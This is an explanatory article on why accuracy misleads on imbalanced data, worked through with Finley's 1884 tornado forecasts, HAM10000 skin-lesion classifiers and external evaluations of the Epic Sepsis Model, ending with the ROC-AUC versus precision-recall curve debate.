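# Why accuracy misleads on imbalanced data, and when to report ROC-AUC or rank-1 identification accuracy instead

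## What accuracy measures, and why the larger class dominates it

A classifier is any rule that sorts cases into classes, such as a mail filter that separates spam from ordinary mail or a laboratory test that separates ill patients from well ones. To test a classifier, an evaluator runs it on cases whose true class is known and compares its answers with the true classes. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. It works for any number of classes and is easy to explain, which is probably why papers and product sheets so often report it first.

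Accuracy becomes misleading when one class is much larger than the rest. Statisticians call such data imbalanced, and most tasks that involve a warning are imbalanced, since disease, fraud and storms are much rarer than their absence. If 1% of cases belong to the rare class, a program that always answers "negative" is right 99% of the time. Google uses this example in its online machine-learning course and calls the program useless. Meteorologists had the same argument over real forecasts in 1884, and several of the measures used today date back to it.

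### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Twice a day Finley marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favorable or unfavorable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A "favorable" forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed through the district in that time. Finley's paper, which appeared that July, gave success rates that mostly exceeded 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pools the whole season into a table of four outcomes, which Finley had not printed:

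| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Such a table is now called a confusion matrix. The positive class is usually the rare one that people care about, in this case tornadoes. The table holds 28 true positives (hits), 72 false positives (false alarms), 23 false negatives (misses) and 2,680 true negatives (correct forecasts of no tornado). Accuracy is the true positives plus the true negatives, divided by the total, which is here (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

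The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied two months later in the same journal with *Finley's Tornado Predictions*. A forecaster who had written "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without "any study of the meteorological record", would have been right 2,752 times, for an accuracy of 98.2%, which is higher than Finley's.

The counts are slightly uncertain, though Gilbert's point does not depend on them. Finley had reports from about 800 stations and admitted that they could not cover the districts, so a few of the 2,680 periods counted as tornado-free may have had unreported tornadoes.

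### The rates inside the table

This table covers Finley's forecasts for 51 occasions with a tornado and 2,752 without, and accuracy combines the two groups. The usual remedy is to compute a separate rate for each.

Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of actual positives that the system flags. Medicine calls it sensitivity. Finley flagged 28 of 51 tornadoes, a recall of 54.9%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags. Finley wrongly flagged 72 of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, an FPR of 2.6%. The complement of FPR, 97.4% here, is called specificity. Recall and FPR are shares of the actual positives and negatives, while precision is the share of flagged cases that were actually positive. Finley issued 100 warnings and 28 came true, so his precision was 28%. Medicine calls this the positive predictive value.

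Balanced accuracy is the average of every class's recall, so each class counts equally regardless of its size. With two classes, the recall of the negative class is called specificity, and Finley's balanced accuracy is the average of his recall on the positive class (54.9%) and his specificity (97.4%).

| Measure | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Recall | 54.9% | 0% |
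| False positive rate | 2.6% | 0% |
| Precision | 28% | undefined (no warnings) |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.1% | 50% |

Of the measures on which a higher value is better, accuracy alone puts the empty forecast ahead. The reason is simple arithmetic.

Call the share of cases that truly belong to the positive class the prevalence. For Finley it is 51 / 2,803, or 1.8%. Out of all cases, the true positives make up prevalence × recall, because the system gets that fraction of the positive class right. The true negatives make up (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR). Accuracy is the sum of the two:

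accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe accuracy as a prevalence-weighted mean of the two class rates. This weighting lets the larger class dominate the result. For Finley's tornado forecasts, accuracy is 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974, or 0.010 + 0.956. Correct tornado forecasts contribute about one percentage point of the 96.6% total, and correct forecasts of no tornado contribute the rest.

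If Finley had caught all 51 tornadoes and issued the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%. That is still below the 98.2% he would have scored by never forecasting a tornado.

The never-positive rule has accuracy 1 − prevalence. Subtracting this from a real system's accuracy gives the system's true positives minus its false positives, divided by the number of cases. The system therefore has higher accuracy than the never-positive rule exactly when more than half of its warnings are correct. Finley had 28 correct warnings and 72 false ones, so the never-positive rule gets 44 more forecasts right. Many useful warning systems for rare events have a precision below one half, so their accuracy is lower than that of a rule that never issues a warning.

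### Gilbert's ratio and Peirce's score

By Murphy's account, Gilbert found the "serious fallacy" in Finley's assumption that forecasts of tornadoes and forecasts of no tornado are equally difficult. Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct forecasts of no tornado and divide hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, which gives 28 / 123, or 0.228. The second remedy also subtracted the hits expected by chance. If 100 warnings were issued at random among 2,803 occasions, 51 of them with tornadoes, the expected number of hits would be 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8. Subtracting those from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.216. Later meteorologists reinvented the simpler ratio at least twice, as the threat score in 1949 and the critical success index in 1975.

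The logician C. S. Peirce took another route that November in the journal *Science*, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Imagine that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the forecasts, and that somebody guessing at random makes the rest and says "tornado" a fraction *g* of the time. The pair will flag a share *i* + (1 − *i*) × *g* of the true tornadoes, since the infallible partner gets all of its own and the guesser hits some by luck. They will flag (1 − *i*) × *g* of the quiet periods, all of them the guesser's doing. Subtract the second share from the first and the guesser drops out:

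*i* = TPR − FPR

Finley's Peirce score, *i*, is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His results match those of a forecaster who knew the answer 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Never forecasting a tornado scores zero, and so does forecasting tornadoes everywhere, every day. In medicine, the same quantity is called Youden's index. Balanced accuracy is Peirce's score rescaled to (1 + *i*) / 2, and it has the same strengths and faults.

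Peirce's score has a weakness when positives are rare. The FPR is then nearly always tiny, so subtracting it from recall leaves a score close to plain recall, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page on forecast verification, points out. If Finley had raised another 72 false alarms, his Peirce score would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497, while his precision would have fallen from 28% to 16%.

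The mathematician M. H. Doolittle joined the argument and came to reject most of it. He thought it was a mistake to average success over two unlike kinds of prediction, and that correcting such averages for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen also doubted that any single number could measure a forecast's worth, and preferred to show what weather had followed each kind of prediction. This objection seems right, and it applies to balanced accuracy too, which also averages two unlike things. A single score is useful for ranking systems, but anyone who has to act on the warnings needs at least recall and precision.

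### Why precision depends on prevalence

Recall and FPR each describe what a system does within one class, so adding more cases of the other class leaves them alone. Precision mixes the classes. In terms of the other rates,

precision = prevalence × TPR / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

We can apply a test with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, which are respectable for many purposes, to 100,000 cases at four levels of prevalence.

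| Prevalence | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 93.5% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 94.9% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 95.0% |

The test is the same in every row. At a prevalence of one half, a flag is very likely to be correct. At one in a thousand, more than 98 flags in 100 are false, because 5% of the negatives far outnumber 80% of the positives. Accuracy meanwhile rises towards 95%, the test's success rate on negatives, because nearly all the cases are negative.

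A precision figure from a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives does not apply where positives are rare, unless someone recomputes it with the real prevalence. A usable alarm for a rare event also needs a far lower FPR than one might expect. For half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, with recall still at 0.80, the FPR would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

### Thresholds, the ROC curve and the area under it

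All the rates so far assume that a classifier outputs a yes or a no. Most classifiers first produce a score, then label a case positive if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more true positives but also more false alarms. Each threshold therefore has its own confusion matrix, and two systems can look different simply because their makers chose different thresholds.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis at every threshold. A perfect system's curve reaches the top left corner, and random guessing gives the diagonal. The area under the curve, ROC-AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

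The area also has a direct reading as a probability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Seven cases are enough to see it:

- positives: 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4
- negatives: 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2

Three positives and four negatives make 12 pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores above all four negatives, the one at 0.7 above three, and the one at 0.4 above two. That is 9 of the 12 pairs, so ROC-AUC is 0.75.

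The area under the curve is also 0.75. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up by 1/3 for each positive it passes and right by 1/4 for each negative. Each negative therefore adds a strip of width 1/4 whose height is the share of positives that score above that negative. The height is 1/3 for the negative at 0.8, because only one positive scores higher. It is 2/3 for the negative at 0.5 and 1 for the last two, so the total area is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

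Prevalence does not affect this calculation. If each negative is replaced with ten copies, positives fall from 3 in 7 to 3 in 43, but the positive scores higher in 90 of the 120 pairs, so the area is still 0.75. Baygin and colleagues accordingly list ROC-AUC among the measures that stay fixed when only the class mix changes. But if the extra negatives are easier or harder to tell from the positives than the old ones, the distribution of scores also changes, and the area will change with it.

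The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. Its area, PR-AUC, is usually computed as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking. In the seven-case example, the positives rank first, third and fifth, where precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the average is 0.76. With ten copies of each negative, the precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and the average falls to 0.43. PR-AUC drops by almost half while ROC-AUC stays the same, even though the classifier and its scores have not changed.

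A PR-AUC needs to be reported with the prevalence, because random ranking yields a precision about equal to the prevalence. That baseline was 0.43 in the small example and is 0.07 in the enlarged one. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) prefer the precision-recall curve for heavily skewed data because many false positives can still amount to a low FPR, though others dispute that preference.

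### More than two classes

With many classes, accuracy is still the sum, over all classes, of each class's share of the cases times its recall. Balanced accuracy instead gives every class's recall the same weight. HAM10000, a collection of skin images, has become a standard example of how the two measures can differ.

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions from a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Of the photographs, 6,705 show melanocytic nevi, which are ordinary moles. Another 1,113 show melanomas, 1,099 benign keratoses, 514 basal cell carcinomas, 327 actinic keratoses, 142 vascular lesions and 115 dermatofibromas. A program that labeled every picture a mole would have an accuracy of 67%. Its balanced accuracy,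 which is the average of its recall on each class, would be one seventh, or 14%, because its recall would be 100% on moles and zero on the other six classes.

Even a classifier that distinguishes the other classes well can miss every melanoma and still have high accuracy. Kotla, Rajasekaran and Rana (2025), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification, ABCDE Feature Quantification*, report an accuracy of around 89% on these images. A classifier that missed all 1,113 melanomas and got every other image right would score 88.9%. Their ROC-AUC of 0.96 for melanoma against everything else shows that their classifier is not like this, but readers could not tell from the accuracy alone.

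Researchers often describe this contrast as micro versus macro averaging. A micro average pools the counts from all classes and computes one rate, while a macro average computes a rate for each class and takes their unweighted mean. When every case has exactly one label, micro-averaged recall is accuracy and macro-averaged recall is balanced accuracy. Micro-averaged precision also equals accuracy in this setting, because each wrong answer counts as both a miss for the true class and a false alarm for the predicted class. Reporting micro-averaged precision and recall alongside accuracy therefore adds no information.

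The choice between plain and balanced accuracy can change the outcome of a competition. In 2018 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran a public competition with HAM10000 as the training set and 1,512 other images as the test set. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* that the organizers ranked entries by balanced accuracy because the class proportions in the data, especially for melanoma, may not match those among real patients. The winner had a balanced accuracy of 0.885 and a plain accuracy of 0.851. The fourth-place entry had a balanced accuracy of 0.856 and a plain accuracy of 0.896, so ranking by plain accuracy would have put it ahead of the top three.

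In the same results, the fourth entry's ROC-AUC, averaged over the seven diagnoses, was about 0.987 and the winner's was about 0.983, so the fourth entry's scores separated the diseases at least as well. It probably lost because it favoured the common classes when turning those scores into a single diagnosis. Different thresholds might have changed the ranking without any improvement to the model. Codella and colleagues would not have decided the contest by mean ROC-AUC either, because part of that area comes from thresholds at which recall is too low for clinical use.

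More recent models still score lower on balanced accuracy than on accuracy. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (Rahi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on held-out HAM10000 lesions. Accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 0.89 and balanced accuracy from 0.68 to 0.76, with a gap of at least 0.11 in every model. The most accurate model, Swin-Tiny, had an accuracy of 0.888 and a balanced accuracy of 0.733. The paper's own model had a lower accuracy, 0.878, but the highest balanced accuracy, 0.764. Balanced accuracy varied by about 0.02 between training runs, which is too little to explain the gap between the two measures but makes the order of the models less certain.

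Some of that variation comes from the measure itself. A fifth of HAM10000, the usual size of a test set, holds about 23 dermatofibroma images. Misclassifying one of them lowers balanced accuracy by 0.6 of a percentage point, while misclassifying one mole image lowers it by about 0.01. Because balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, each case in a small class has a large effect on the average, so the class counts belong next to it.

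### When accuracy is a fair report

Accuracy is a reasonable rough summary when the classes are nearly balanced. At a prevalence of one half, the formula gives the average of recall and specificity, which is balanced accuracy, and near one half the two measures stay close. Accuracy still doesn't show how the errors divide between the classes. With balanced classes, a classifier with 100% recall and a 30% FPR has an accuracy of 85%, and so does one with 70% recall and no false positives.

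Accuracy can also be fair on imbalanced data if two conditions hold. First, the class mix in the test must match the mix where the system will be used, or the formula must be weighted by the real mix. Second, a miss must do as much harm as a false alarm. Under those conditions, one minus accuracy is proportional to the average harm per case, so a user who wants the least harm should choose the most accurate system, even if it never gives a warning.

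Tornado forecasts fail the second condition. Finley's forecasts left 23 misses and 72 false alarms, while never forecasting a tornado would have left 51 misses and no false alarms. His forecasts therefore avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms, a good trade if a missed tornado does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. According to Murphy, Nichols made the general argument in 1890 that the more a correct warning is worth compared with the harm of a false one, the lower the probability that justifies giving it. The Signal Service seems to have considered false alarms very harmful. According to NOAA, the US agency for weather and oceans, the Service banned the word "tornado" from its official forecasts, partly because its observing network was too limited and partly because it feared mass panic.

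## A hospital sepsis alert judged by ROC-AUC

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a missed case does much more harm than a false alarm. Many hospitals therefore run software that monitors patients for it. One of the most common programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also supplies many American hospitals' electronic patient records. Researchers have tested it at many hospitals, mostly with ROC-AUC, with overall results from 0.47 to 0.94. Differences between hospitals and between the model's two versions explain some of this spread, but much of it comes from how the researchers counted.

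### From score to alert

The first version is a penalized logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the sum into a risk of sepsis. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) lists the inputs as demographics, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic built the formula from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

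The software recalculates every patient's score several times an hour. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is meant to be the percent chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Each hospital picks a threshold, and staff get an alert the first time a patient's score reaches it. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

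Researchers usually represent each hospital stay by its highest score before sepsis began, or before discharge if sepsis never developed. A stay triggers a timely alert if and only if that score reaches the threshold.

### The 2021 test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition 2,552 stays involved sepsis, a prevalence of 6.6%.

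The team reported the totals, the alerts at a threshold of 6 and the missed cases. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert had 33% recall, 83% specificity and 12% precision, and it fired during 18% of all stays. Its accuracy was (843 + 29,775) / 38,455, or 79.6%, compared with 93.4% for a program that never alerted.

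The alert carried some information, even though the hospital would have had higher accuracy with it switched off. It flagged 6,971 stays and found 843 cases of sepsis, while picking that many stays at random would have found about 463. Its ROC-AUC was 0.63, which means that if you pair a stay with sepsis and a stay without it, the one with sepsis had the higher top score in 63% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%. News reports said the model sorts patients correctly 63% of the time, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

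Epic had told its customers that the ROC-AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Singh explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize, and when. The two groups had tested the same scores against different definitions of sepsis, and Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

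### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about precision, although 6 was within Epic's own suggested range and a higher threshold would have lowered recall below 33%. The objection does not affect the ROC-AUC of 0.63, because ROC-AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

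The company also told MedCity News (2021) that the study ignored the "fine tuning" a hospital must do before using the model. It may have meant choosing a threshold, which would not change the ROC-AUC, or refitting the formula to local patients, which could have raised it. Epic's second version allows this refitting.

Epic's best argument concerned 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic said a live alert would probably have caught them. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who were missed by the model and not treated in time. On these figures, the model found roughly a fifth of the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference, and it produced 38 alerts for each one. A hospital might reasonably accept or refuse that trade-off,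 but it can't decide from accuracy or ROC-AUC.

Epic cited two other studies. The 2019 Colorado preprint, which lists Epic among its authors' affiliations, found the model more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score. A study at Prisma Health in South Carolina linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improves outcomes, apparently the published form of the Prisma work. They see a high potential for bias in that study because it compared periods before and after the alert began and used billing codes to identify sepsis patients.

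### Comparing hospitals

Sepsis is several times more common in some hospitals than in others, which makes accuracy nearly useless for comparing an alert's performance across them. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model from 11 sites, where prevalence ranged from 4.0% to 12.1%. A program that never alerted would have been 96% accurate at the site with the lowest prevalence and 88% accurate at the site with the highest, but its ROC-AUC would have been 0.5 at every site. Epic's model had ROC-AUCs between 0.54 and 0.72. The pooled estimate was 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, all of it below the range Epic had reported.

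Precision has the same problem as accuracy, as tests of the second version show. Epic released that version in 2022, replacing the single formula with a combination of many small decision trees that hospitals can refit to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, setting the threshold at each so that recall was 60%. The two accuracy columns below are calculated from the rates they reported.

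| Health system | Prevalence | ROC-AUC | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 82% | 96% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 86% | 94% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 93% | 97% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 95% | 98% |

Oregon has the highest precision because sepsis is more common there, but the model separates patients with sepsis from those without it better at Emory and MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's prevalence and kept its own recall and specificity, about half of its alerts would be correct. The 26% precision still matters to a nurse in Oregon, but ROC-AUC is the better measure for comparing how well the model works across hospitals.

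### What moves the area

Hospitals with more sepsis often have sicker patients overall, which can lower the ROC-AUC. Nine of Patel and colleagues' 11 sites belong to one study. Among those nine, the two with the most sepsis, about 12% each, had the lowest ROC-AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* also reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Such patients often have abnormal vital signs even without sepsis, so it is harder to tell which of them have it.

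Easy patients, by contrast, raise the area, so an area calculated over all encounters is of little use to a hospital that wants an alert for its wards. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in the northeastern United States, and found an area of 0.89. But 68% of those encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of these visits involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area was 0.75. When the team instead judged each score by whether sepsis began within eight hours, the area was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

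The ROC-AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. For the same model and the same encounters, it was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition Epic had used to train the model, and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. This makes it hard to tell how much the second version improved on the first by comparing its ROC-AUC with the 0.63 reported in 2021. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both versions on the same encounters. The first version had ROC-AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second scored higher at every site.

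The largest swing comes from the moment at which researchers stop counting scores. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and these orders enter the record from which the model computes its score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 stays at Michigan with three different cutoffs:

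| Scores counted | ROC-AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The area of 0.87 is less impressive because it includes scores from patients whom doctors were already treating. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed the first treatment order before the patient met the criteria, so even the area of 0.62 partly reflects their decisions. When only scores from before any such order were counted, the model did no better than chance.

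Borrowed judgment does not account for all of that last drop. A model has less information earlier in a stay, and the ROC-AUC of Kamran and colleagues' own simple model, which used no clinicians' orders, also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier cutoff also changes the mix of patients and scores, so the difference between two ROC-AUCs does not measure how much the model took from clinicians. Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had studied the same model in different clinical workflows and published good results for patients.

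The second version's ROC-AUC fell less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss before treatment, but their evidence is weaker. Under the research definition, they dated the onset of sepsis by the culture or the antibiotics, so removing scores after those orders could hardly change the result. When they removed scores after the first lactate order, which is not part of that definition, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

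### One score per stay or many

Nurses see alerts as they arrive, but the usual test uses only one top score per stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the model both ways on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. For the per-stay test, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The ROC-AUC was 0.86. For each hour of a stay, they then took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average ROC-AUC was 0.62.

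Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-stay method overstates the model's performance. It discards false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for those with it, so the model had little time to give them a high score.

The gap was much smaller in other studies. Wong and colleagues found an ROC-AUC of 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged each score by what happened in the next four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues used the model without local refitting, which may explain some of the difference. They also computed a separate area for each hour since admission and averaged them, so giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, does not raise the result.

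Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the average ROC-AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

### Alerts per case

These areas don't measure a nurse's workload. The number of alerts that staff must answer to find one true case is 1 divided by precision. In the 2021 test, precision was 12%, so staff who responded only to the first alert in each stay would have answered about 8 alerts per case. Healthcare Innovation reports 15, which does not fit that precision. If staff had rechecked the patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case.

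Staff can have fewer alerts to answer per sepsis case even when the ROC-AUC is lower. When Wong and colleagues tested the second version at Michigan on whether sepsis would begin within four hours, its ROC-AUC was 0.75 and staff would have had to answer 69 alerts per case. When they tested it on the whole remaining stay, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.72, but the alerts per case fell to 8. More patients develop sepsis over a whole stay than in four hours, so a larger share of the alerts are correct, although it is harder to predict which patients will develop it.

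Recall was also measured on only some of the patients with sepsis. Epic advises against using the second version's scores in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the 60% recall there amounts to about 42% of all the patients with sepsis who came to the hospital.

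### Whether the probabilities are right

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If Epic halved every score, ROC-AUC would not change, but a patient's stated risk of 10% would become 5%. Calibration is how closely stated risks match observed rates. If the scores are well calibrated, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk develop sepsis. The first version was poorly calibrated in the 2021 test, which matters because the score is supposed to be a percent chance.

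The second version's score also runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and in their data precision never rose above 50% at any threshold. The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. To reach 60% recall, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had fewer false alarms and missed more sepsis cases, but its ROC-AUC would not have changed.

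## The dispute over ROC-AUC and the precision-recall curve

Researchers mostly judged the sepsis alert by ROC-AUC. A common view is that they should have used PR-AUC, because ROC-AUC makes a classifier look too good when positives are rare, as they are with sepsis.

The best case for this advice is the workload of the people who check the flagged cases. Suppose a bank screens a million card payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and each of two detectors catches 800 of the frauds. The first raises 1,000 false alarms and the second raises 10,000, so the second gives the bank's investigators six times as many payments to check. On an ROC plot the two look almost the same, with FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, because the FPR divides the false alarms by nearly a million honest payments. A precision-recall curve makes the difference obvious because it plots precision, which is 44% for the first detector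 and 7% for the second.

### One set of tables, two curves

The two curves are more closely related than the bank example suggests. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that anyone who knows the class sizes can convert an ROC curve into a precision-recall curve and back, except at zero recall, where precision no longer determines the number of false positives. The conversion is possible because each threshold produces one confusion matrix on a fixed test set, and that matrix gives one point on each plot.

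They also proved that if one classifier's curve lies on or above another's everywhere on the ROC plot, it does so on the precision-recall plot too, and vice versa. At any recall, both classifiers have the same number of true positives. The one with the lower FPR has fewer false positives and therefore higher precision, and the converse also holds. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can therefore rank the two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross.

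When curves cross, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can disagree sharply about which ranking is better. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first had a ROC-AUC of 0.813 and a PR-AUC of 0.514. The second had a higher ROC-AUC, 0.875, but a PR-AUC of only 0.038. The first put more than half of the positives near the top and ranked the rest poorly.

They also warn against joining points with straight lines when computing a PR-AUC. Straight lines are correct on an ROC plot but give too high an area on a precision-recall plot. In their extreme example, a classifier's only known point had 2% recall and 100% precision, on data with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. Straight lines gave an area of 0.50, while the correct calculation gave 0.031. Average precision avoids this error because it draws no lines between points.

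### Equal ROC-AUC, unequal precision

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulations to argue for the precision-recall curve. They drew random scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared five levels of performance from random to perfect.

Two of those levels have the same ROC-AUC, 0.8, but very different errors. In one, which can be called Early, many positives score above nearly all the negatives, while the other positives lie scattered down the list. In the other, Late, plenty of negatives score as high as the best positives, but very few positives score low. The score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier used imply a simple formula for each ROC curve:

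- Early: TPR = FPR^(1/4)
- Late: TPR = 1 − (1 − FPR)^4

The area under each is 4/5. The table applies the formulas to 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

| FPR | False alarms | Recall, Early | Recall, Late | Precision, Early | Precision, Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 32% | 4% | 76% | 28% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 56% | 34% | 36% | 26% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 84% | 94% | 14% | 16% |

The curves cross at an FPR of about 28%. Early is better at stricter thresholds and Late at looser ones.

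Saito and Rehmsmeier drew attention to the threshold at which Late has 50% recall. It produces about 160 false positives among 1,000 negatives and about 1,600 among 10,000, so precision falls from about 75% to about 25% while the point on the ROC plot stays in the same place.

In these simulations, precision falls for both classifiers when negatives multiply, because positives become less prevalent. But Early has a higher PR-AUC than Late even with equal classes, and imbalance widens the gap. From the formulas, the areas are about 0.84 for Early and 0.74 for Late with equal classes, and about 0.51 and 0.23 with ten negatives per positive.

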